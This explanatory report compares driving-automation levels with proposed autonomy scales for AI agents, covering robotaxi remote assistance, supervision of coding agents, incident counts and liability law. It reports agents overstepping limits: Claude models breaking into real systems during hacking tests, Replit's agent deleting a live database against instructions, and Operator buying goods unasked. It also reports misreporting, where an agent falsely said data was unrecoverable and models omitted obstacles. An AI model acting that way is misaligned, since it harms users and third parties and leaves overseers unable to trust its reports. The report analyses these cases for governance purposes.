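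A Level 4 car doesn't depend on a driver's attention, but it often gets help from remote assistants. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously but answer questions the cars send, and a car's system may reject the answer. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October, so the ratio has probably changed.

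Those figures limit how much the humans can be doing. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work about 11,800 hours a week, and Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if they were never idle, that is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, so they can't be driving the cars remotely most of the time. They could still be answering a ten-second question on every ride, and nobody outside the company knows whether they are. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026.

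The companies also give remote staff different powers. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which makes them drivers in the ordinary sense. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that in July Tesla submitted a crash report classified as a remote operator collision. At Waymo, only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Several companies said that the car is often designed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the connection fails, typically at the side of the road. J3016 requires this fallback at Level 4.

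A person can affect how a self-driving car drives without touching any controls. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

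The car had already stopped correctly, so the human assistant's answer made things worse. Waymo has said that its system can reject bad advice, but it did not do so here. Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant had held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had caused the error. Markey's objection to overseas staff does not apply, because the assistant was in Michigan. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

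Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car asking for help may revert to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. This has some merit, because recognising a school bus's signals is part of the dynamic driving task, and the car briefly left that part to a human. But J3016 doesn't count a remote assistant who identifies an object for the car as its driver, and the Austin assistant did much the same. Koopman's reading would also make the assistant a driver, even though the assistant had only one question to answer and couldn't brake the car. Blaming the assistant for the manoeuvre would come close to creating a moral crumple zone.

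Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over a problem involving school buses. On 6 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* (2026), NHTSA noted that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. NHTSA directed its questions to Waymo, regardless of which person had answered the car's questions.

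### How people supervise a coding agent

The best public data on how people supervise an AI agent come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes, edits and runs computer programs. By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically.

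People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Beginners review each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, experienced users have moved from approving the computer's choices to vetoing them.

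That can be a sensible change. In the experiments, people who decided on every action still let through many that went too far, so giving up the prompts may reduce protection only slightly. Programs can also be tested, and mistakes in them can often be reversed. Someone who ignores forty harmless file edits and then examines the finished program may do better than someone who clicks "approve" forty times. Data from Anthropic's employees offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the software was also improving, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company are not typical users.

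The same figures are also consistent with neglect. Interruptions may rise only because users who have switched off approval prompts have no other way to stop the agent. Auto-approved work probably also runs longer, leaving more time to interrupt it. And the two averages could come partly from different people, some who approve everything and walk away and others who watch closely.

Users don't always interrupt an agent to supervise it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Similarly, the Tesla drivers responded to their cars more often as the month went on, which meant they were paying less attention.

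The experienced users are an unusual group as well. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging almost five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent had presumably stopped using it. Anthropic also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept agent-written code, possibly because they give better instructions or because they check less.

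To tell neglect from good supervision, researchers would need to know how many serious mistakes users missed. The logs record when a user stopped the agent but not when the user should have stopped it. A company could estimate the number of missed mistakes by having experts review a sample of finished work and then checking whether users had caught the errors. Without such a review, the safest conclusion is that the number of approvals is weak evidence of how closely users were paying attention.

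Supervision is harder to see outside programming. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions and found some human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. Agents seem to get less supervision on harder work, although some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

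Exposure is growing too. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that people spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That is half a working week, and few people could study every action for that long.

### When an agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Of the stops Anthropic analysed, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for a missing password or other access. These stops resemble a car's takeover requests, except that the agent asks for a decision and then carries on with the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

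In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a budget from a spreadsheet that someone has since deleted. The agent fills in last year's figures and returns a tidy document without mentioning that the spreadsheet is missing. It should have told the user, just as a Level 3 car should send a takeover request when it reaches roadworks it can't handle.

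On the road, a missing request matters because the driver has only seconds to react. The budget may sit in a folder for a week, so the user still has time to check it and fix the problem, but she has less reason to check because the agent has given no sign of trouble. If a Level 3 user may look away until the car alerts her, a user who has been promised the same by an agent's deployer has a good excuse for not finding the gap herself. The excuse is weaker if the deployer told her to check everything, as a Level 2 manufacturer does. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. The company that runs the agent can therefore address a problem that the user can't, since she doesn't know when the agent has failed to mention an obstacle.

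### Leaving the simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had connected them to the internet. Testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. Anthropic explained in July that the task in the first three cases was to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

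A car can leave its operational design domain unnoticed in much the same way. For example, a prototype set up for a closed test track could drive onto a public road through a gate left open. British and Chinese rules make the company responsible for keeping a self-driving feature within its domain. By that reasoning, the responsibility here lies with Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, as no user was involved. Anthropic accepted a large part of it, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two flaws in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

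The comparison is less useful for explaining what went wrong in the system itself. A car outside its domain is dangerous because it may drive badly, for example when snow covers the lane markings, but the Claude models performed their task well. The same steps that solve an exercise in a simulation are a break-in on someone else's server, so an agent's domain has to include whose computer it is using and whether the owner has agreed. The models had some evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic saw a model recognise a real target and stop unprompted in only the most recent of the first three incidents.

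An agent might not stop even when it has been told that it has left its domain. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, although newer Claude models attacked less. A carmaker can largely solve the domain problem with maps, sensors and a rule that the feature switches off at the boundary. An agent's developer also has to make sure that the model acts on the information it has about the boundary. Until models do so reliably, cutting off internet access is safer than relying on a written instruction.

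### A dozen eggs and a database

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent bought a dozen for about $31, including fees, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked him to confirm the purchase.

In July the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

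Neither man had approved the action that caused the harm, so neither company could point to his approval. That makes these cases easier than the flight to Lisbon, which the user did approve. Both customers also had large audiences, and a company has good reasons to apologise quickly to someone who can embarrass it. Their cases don't show how a company would treat an unknown customer with the same complaint. A company can also apologise and give a refund without admitting that the law required either.

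Replit's remedy was to separate the test and production databases, so the agent's next mistake will probably damage only test data, whether or not the user is paying attention. Carmakers can similarly limit harm by preventing a self-driving feature from running on unsuitable roads.

### Miles, runs and transcripts

Outsiders can examine the safety record of driverless cars because US regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared those reports with police records for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Companies report minor bumps that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They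 judged only 22% of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Even miles are an imperfect unit. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half the miles it now drives carry no passenger. A crash rate per mile will therefore look lower than one per passenger mile. Still, anyone can convert between the two rates, and a mile is the same at every company.

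AI agents have no equivalent record. Anthropic first found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000 runs. It later found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. That works out to about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, although the number of known incidents rose. A user can't estimate from either figure how likely her own agent is to do something similar, since agents are not normally told to break into computers.

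Companies also choose much of what becomes public. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing incidents that embarrassed it, but its first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Its staff found it only while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate independently. The seven robotaxi companies did not disclose their intervention rates even when a senator asked for them. When a developer publishes no incidents, its agent may be safe, or the developer may not have looked for any.

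For AI agents, a count of irreversible actions might be the closest equivalent to miles driven. A single payment or deletion can do more harm than reading a thousand files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible; sending an email to a customer is one example. If developers reported how many irreversible actions their agents took, how many of those a human approved and how many went wrong, outsiders could compare agents and see whether the approvals helped.

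## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy for AI agents, most with five or six levels like SAE's. The scales grade different things, and only one includes a rule about who should pay for an agent's mistakes.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early scale in 2023. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades how much control over a program passes from people to an AI model. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the role an agent's design gives its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, has two scales, one for what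 an agent can do and one for what it is permitted to do. The liability rule comes from *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

| Scale | What it grades | Lowest and highest level | Taken from SAE | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role in a task | No AI; AI as an agent | The idea of numbered levels | No rule |
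| Mitchell and colleagues | Which parts of a program the model controls | Simple processor; fully autonomous agent | Nothing | No rule |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How far the agent acts without direction | A.0; A.5 | All six levels, reworded | No rule, but advice on oversight |
| Feng and colleagues | How much the design involves the user | User as operator; user as observer | Nothing | No rule |
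| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | C1 and A1; C5 and A5 | Nothing | Accountability inside one company |
| Interface | Range of tasks, user's control, access to outside tools | Level 1; Level 5 | The analogy, by way of UK law | Civil liability moves from user to developer |

### From tools to programs that write programs

Morris and colleagues mainly wanted to define progress towards artificial general intelligence. They rated AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle, and added a separate scale for autonomy. At Level 0 a person works without AI. At Levels 1 to 4 the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. It is an "agent" only at Level 5, where it works entirely alone. Most products now sold as agents would not reach Level 5, because they still stop to ask their users questions.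 Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition and that even OpenAI and Anthropic define it differently.

Morris and colleagues also argued that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable. Several later scales are based on this idea.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, base their levels on how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, a *simple processor*, the program prints whatever the model produces, and the model has no effect on what the program does next. In a *router*, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the *tool call* level, it also chooses which tool to run and what information to give it. A *multi-step agent* decides what to do next and when to stop, using only the tools its developers supplied. A *fully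 autonomous agent* writes new code and runs it.

The paper argues that risks grow with each level because people give up more control. At the first four levels, for example, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the last level writes its own code and could open a security hole that nobody had planned for. The paper concludes that developers should not build such agents.

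This top level is hard to apply to coding agents. Claude Code writes and runs programs, so it would seem to be fully autonomous even when a beginner approves every action. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to an isolated test computer. Under either definition, the scale classifies agents by which decisions a programmer has left to the model and takes little account of human supervision.

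The paper also shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, but in February 2025, the month their paper appeared, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for a columnist without asking him.

### The SAE levels, reworded

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel follow SAE's driving levels most closely. They keep six levels and most of the names, and replace the driver with a *principal*, the person or people an agent acts for.

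| Level | SAE: the car | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human does all the driving | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | The system does both while a human watches | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take control |
| 3 | The system drives, and a human is the fallback | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
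| 4 | The system drives and performs the fallback, within its domain | Does everything in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them |
| 5 | The same, without a limited domain | Does everything without oversight or control |

The first three levels carry over to agents fairly well, but the next two change. A Level 3 car asks a human to take over a job it can no longer do, whereas an A.3 agent asks the human for a decision and then carries on. At A.4, the principal steps in if the agent leaves its proper circumstances or misbehaves. This makes the human the fallback again, as in a Level 3 car. A Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, but the agent scale has no equivalent requirement.

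The need for supervision also changes in opposite directions on the two scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an A.1 agent may need only periodic review, and that an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a means of overriding it. A Level 2 car needs someone to watch it continuously, while a Level 4 car is designed to drive without anyone watching. Both approaches make sense, because SAE's committee was recording who does the work, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to know how much could go wrong if nobody checks it. But a reader who knows the SAE levels could easily conclude that an A.4 agent is safe to leave alone.

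They grade agents on autonomy and three other properties. *Efficacy* depends on how much an agent can change and on where it acts, whether in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. *Goal complexity* concerns how far it can break a large goal into smaller ones, and *generality* how many kinds of task it can handle. They put a Waymo car at A.4 for autonomy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with access to tools, at A.3, but gave Claude the higher score for generality.

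Efficacy is useful for thinking about accidents because it can change while the software stays the same. When a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the internet during hacking tests, the models were no more autonomous than before, but they could now damage real systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name liability as a governance problem but don't say who should pay for such damage.

### What the user is there to do

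Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At Level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the tasks. She can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the work and asks for her preferences. She can pause it or request changes but may not be able to take over directly.

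At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or permission for a risky step. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency stop.

All five versions of the agent have the same model and tools. An agent that could write the whole report alone is still at Level 1 if its developer built it to wait for instructions. This is close to the reasoning in J3016, where a feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, although Feng and colleagues don't refer to the SAE levels.

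As with the driving levels, an investigator could learn from an agent's level what was supposed to happen, but not what actually happened. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at Level 2 and Replit's agent at Level 3, based on the versions available in June 2025. Operator bought the eggs, and Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Both agents were designed to give the user a say, but neither user had one in these incidents.

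### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest making that expectation official. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with an *autonomy case*, a documented argument that the agent never operates above a given level. The outside body would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, it would receive an *autonomy certificate* stating the highest level at which it may operate with a particular set of tools and in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent a new tool.

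Certification would be stricter than the SAE system, in which carmakers assign levels to their own features. Feng and colleagues don't say how courts would treat a certificate, but it could be valuable evidence. If an agent certified for Level 3 spent a user's money without consulting her, its developer could hardly argue that she should have expected it.

The method Feng and colleagues sketch for testing an agent's level partly measures how good the agent is, which they had set out to keep separate from autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a user helps by approving or rejecting its actions, then by giving advice, and so on until it succeeds. The amount of help determines the level. An agent that works entirely alone but does its job badly would therefore fail the Level 5 test, even though it meets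 the definition of Level 5, which is that its user can only watch.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has already applied the five roles, without certificates, to 30 widely used products. Ordinary chat assistants ranged from Level 1 to Level 3, and web-browsing agents mostly operated at Levels 4 and 5. Business agents were often at Level 1 or 2 while an employee was setting them up, and at Levels 3 to 5 once they ran by themselves. ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval at the checkout, covered Levels 2 to 4. So an AI product often has no single level, just as a car with several features has none. A driver has to press a button to change features, but Staufer and colleagues warn that people typing into a chat window may not realise which request will make the assistant act on a real website.

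*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) converts the roles into risk ratings for organisations that build their own agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The framework also scores twelve features of the agent, and a top score on any one of them makes the agent high risk. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions is therefore high risk even if its user is closely involved. That seems sensible, since a user who is a collaborator can lose as much money as one who is an observer.

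### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues object that most autonomy scales mix ability with authority. A junior employee, for example, may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's signature. The researchers therefore grade each agent separately on ability and authority.

The capability grade has five levels. A C1 tool returns a result when called, a C2 agent can advise, a C3 agent can complete a task that someone has defined, a C4 agent can work out the tasks from a goal, and a C5 system could run a whole operation.

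The permission grade runs from A1 to A5, which are unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 to A.5. At A1 a person calls the agent for each small task. At A2 the agent gives advice, and people carry out the actions. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. At A4 people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. At A5 the organisation sets policies and delegates the decisions to the agent.

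A review begins with the agent's capability, which limits its permission level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. The reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

ExxonMobil has used this scheme on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Zheng and colleagues rated it C4 but gave it only A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but has only A2, because the company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. The system may therefore recommend equipment but not act.

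Each permission level also has a description of what a failure means. At A1 the person who called the agent corrects the error. By A4 most failures come from badly chosen goals or limits, and at A5 the organisation that delegated the decision is accountable for it. These rules work inside ExxonMobil because the same company builds the agents, decides what they may do and employs the people who use them, but they don't determine what the company would owe an outsider.

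The distinction between capability and permission is helpful for assigning blame because a person decides to give permission. If a company lets an agent run unsupervised when its own reviewers recommended supervision, the fault lies mainly with whoever overruled them. In consumer products, the user often gives that permission. Someone who sets Claude Code to approve every action automatically has raised its permission level without changing its ability. The user's responsibility for the result depends on what they knew about the risk and whether the developer should have offered the option.

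### A scale for deciding who pays

Interface proposes that liability for harm caused by AI agents should follow control, an idea that first appeared in *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper that used the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as its case study. The proposal responds to the difficulty of proving negligence. A victim generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. When an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer intended or foresaw, it may be hard to show that anyone was careless, and several companies may have supplied parts of the agent.

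An agent's level on this scale depends on its range of tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools and websites. Level 1 is a simple agent, and Level 5 is one that decides and acts with minimal human involvement. Interface groups everyone who builds the model, connects it to tools or otherwise shapes the agent together as "developers", who would often be jointly responsible. Victims would then not have to work out which company made the crucial mistake. But a travel site that only offers somebody else's agent might have to share the cost of compensation for harm caused by a model it cannot inspect.

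The brief gives two versions of its rule for when liability shifts from users to developers, and they differ on Level 3. In the summary, liability stays largely with the user at Levels 1 and 2, begins moving to developers at Levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on them at Level 5. In the main text, users remain liable through Level 3, and liability shifts at Levels 4 and 5. The two versions could be consistent if developers bear only a small share at Level 3, but Interface doesn't specify shares, so the brief could support either answer about who pays for a Level 3 agent's mistake.

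Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) also give an unreliable account of British law in their brief for Interface. They describe both the 2018 and the 2024 Acts as using a classification based on levels of autonomy, and in a background box in the PDF version they link the Acts to SAE Level 3 and above. The link is tolerable as shorthand, since a Level 2 feature could not qualify, but the 2024 Act has a single self-driving test and no levels. In the main text, they also write that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and infer that users in charge of an agent should be liable too. Under the 2024 Act, however, the user-in-charge has immunity for the driving, as they correctly state in the introduction.

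These errors matter because Interface presents the Acts as a precedent for moving liability gradually. British law has a single threshold, so it supports a rule under which an agent's user stops being responsible once the agent has met some official standard, but not a rule that divides liability differently at each of five levels. Interface could still defend its principle without the precedent, since it is reasonable for people to answer for what they are best placed to control.

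Interface suggests several uses for the levels besides dividing liability. Courts could consult them when deciding what reasonable care means for a user or a developer. Legislators could use them to decide where to impose strict liability. Interface thinks agents at Levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify strict liability, but Level 5 agents may be. Whether a Level 4 agent is that dangerous would depend on safeguards, such as limits on the websites it can use or a sign-off before it spends money.

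Interface also hopes that developers would build more of those safeguards to avoid the heavier liability at Level 5. They probably would, but a safeguard should lower a developer's liability only if it works. If adding an approval prompt is enough to bring an agent down to Level 3, a developer can shift liability to its users with a prompt as uninformative as the shortest one that Hossain and colleagues tested. Interface's remedy is to ask how a reasonable average person would interact with the system. A court applying that test would have to examine the prompt itself, and the level would matter much less.

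The opposite danger is that users of Level 5 agents will use them carelessly because they don't expect to pay for any harm. Interface therefore proposes that users keep a duty of care in choosing an agent and deciding to use it. It argues that this duty should be stricter than for users of self-driving cars, because no authority has approved the agent as safe. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether the British rules work, and that there is no agreed way to measure an agent's level.

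*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes another way to decide who pays, based on how the user and the agent interacted. The user may have used the agent purely as a tool, planned the work together with it, or watched it drift into something that nobody chose. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings would cover the first situation. For joint planning, courts would borrow the test they use for independent contractors, which depends on how much control the client had. This avoids the problem that one product can operate at three different levels in an afternoon, although a court would need a good record of the interaction.

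### The flight to Lisbon on three scales

The travel site's agent that books the flight to Lisbon for Anna's wedding asks for approval before it pays. The site might also test two variants. The first would pay without asking, and the user could only watch or press stop. The second would ask before paying, but would compare fares by writing and running a small program.

| Version of the agent | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
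|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before paying | Multi-step agent, fourth of five | A.3 | Level 4, approver |
| Pays without asking | Multi-step agent, fourth of five | A.4 | Level 5, observer |
| Asks before paying, writes its own program | Fully autonomous agent, fifth of five | A.3 | Level 4, approver |

The scales differ on which variant is more autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues rank the variant that writes a program higher, and removing the approval prompt doesn't change an agent's level on their scale. The other two scales rank the variant that pays without asking higher, whether or not it writes a program. Renumbering the levels couldn't fix this, because the scales put the two variants in opposite orders. A security engineer would have good reason to worry about the program, while the user, whose money is at stake, would care more about the prompt.

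The term "a Level 3 agent" means very little unless the speaker names the scale, because even scales that agree on the order can give the same agent different numbers. The basic agent is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. In the agent index, Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as corresponding to Feng's Level 2. That would fit if the site let the user take over the browser halfway through, because she would then be a collaborator, which is the user's role at Level 2.

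Only Interface's scale has a rule for who pays if the agent books a ticket for the wrong month and the user approves it. But Interface lists user approval of payments as an example of a control for "Level 3 or 4 agents", and its main text makes the user liable at Level 3 and moves liability away from her at Level 4. Most people who buy things through an agent will probably use one that needs their approval for payments, and they can't tell from the rule whether they would have to pay for the ticket.

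### Whether raters would agree

No study appears to have tested whether independent raters give the same agent the same level. A court would need such a test if it used levels to divide damages between a user and a developer, since each would have a reason to argue for a different level. Carmakers can manage without one because they declare the levels themselves.

The agent index gives only limited evidence of how well people agree on autonomy levels. Its annotators worked from public documents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or under 3%, but the full set of fields covers everything from prices to safety tests, and the reviewer was checking an existing answer rather than producing one independently. Agreeing on a range, such as Levels 2 to 4, is also easier than agreeing on a single level.

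*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) studied how much AI autonomy software developers would accept, using several AI models to sort the developers' written answers onto a five-level scale. The researchers gave more weight to agreement between models from different families, since related models might share errors. They allowed ambiguous answers to fall on the boundary between two levels. The models classified people's opinions about AI rather than agents themselves.

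*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a way to avoid human judgment by using an agent's code to score its impact and the oversight built into it. Feng and colleagues reply that the code doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. Zheng and colleagues want their levels to be clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion, but they leave the study of how those judgments vary to future work. They could start by giving descriptions of the two systems they have already graded to reviewers who haven't seen the grades.

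## What existing law says about the acts of AI agents

Courts already decide disputes about AI software without using a scale of autonomy. Most of the rules they apply are older than AI agents and treat the software as a tool of the person or company using it, however much it does by itself. When an agent buys something, these rules make it fairly easy to decide whose purchase it was, but they are less helpful for deciding who should bear the loss if the purchase was a mistake.

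### Whose purchase it was

Suppose the agent buys the ticket to Lisbon for the wrong month, and the user refuses to pay because she never saw the date. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, covers this. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The drafters had in mind a bookshop's website and a carmaker's computer that orders parts, but the definition fits an AI agent well enough.

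A contract normally requires people to intend it. According to the Act's official comments, that intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine. Under section 9, an order sent by a company's computer is the company's act, just like an order typed by an employee. The user therefore can't get out of the contract merely by showing that she didn't review the ticket.

The agent's autonomy doesn't change this. The ticket is hers whether she approved it or was asleep when the agent paid. The comments mention that AI might one day produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. That suggests courts could include such agents in the definition, not release their users from the contracts.

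The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached a similar result in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that its older texts assumed each party ran its own software, whereas people now use systems run by someone else, over which they have little control. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the Lisbon example, the travel site deployed the agent, but the traveller chose the destination and budget and would get the flight, so the purchase would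 probably be attributed to her.

UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that software has a will of its own. SAE's committee had a similar objection to "autonomous vehicle". UNCITRAL's Model Law separates attribution from liability. If a travel site's agent books a flight after confusing a wedding with an engagement party, the traveller may owe the airline the fare and still have a claim against the site for supplying the agent.

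### When the agent gets it wrong

The American Act's rule on mistakes protects people from their own errors when they deal with somebody else's software. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, which the official comments describe as showing all the information the customer entered.

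An approval prompt is a kind of confirmation screen, so a travel site that uses one might defeat a customer's claim under this rule. If the prompt left out the date, she could argue that it gave her no real chance to notice the error. But she would first have to show that the error was hers and that the agent was acting for the site, not for her. When the agent makes the mistake, the Act leaves the matter to ordinary contract law.

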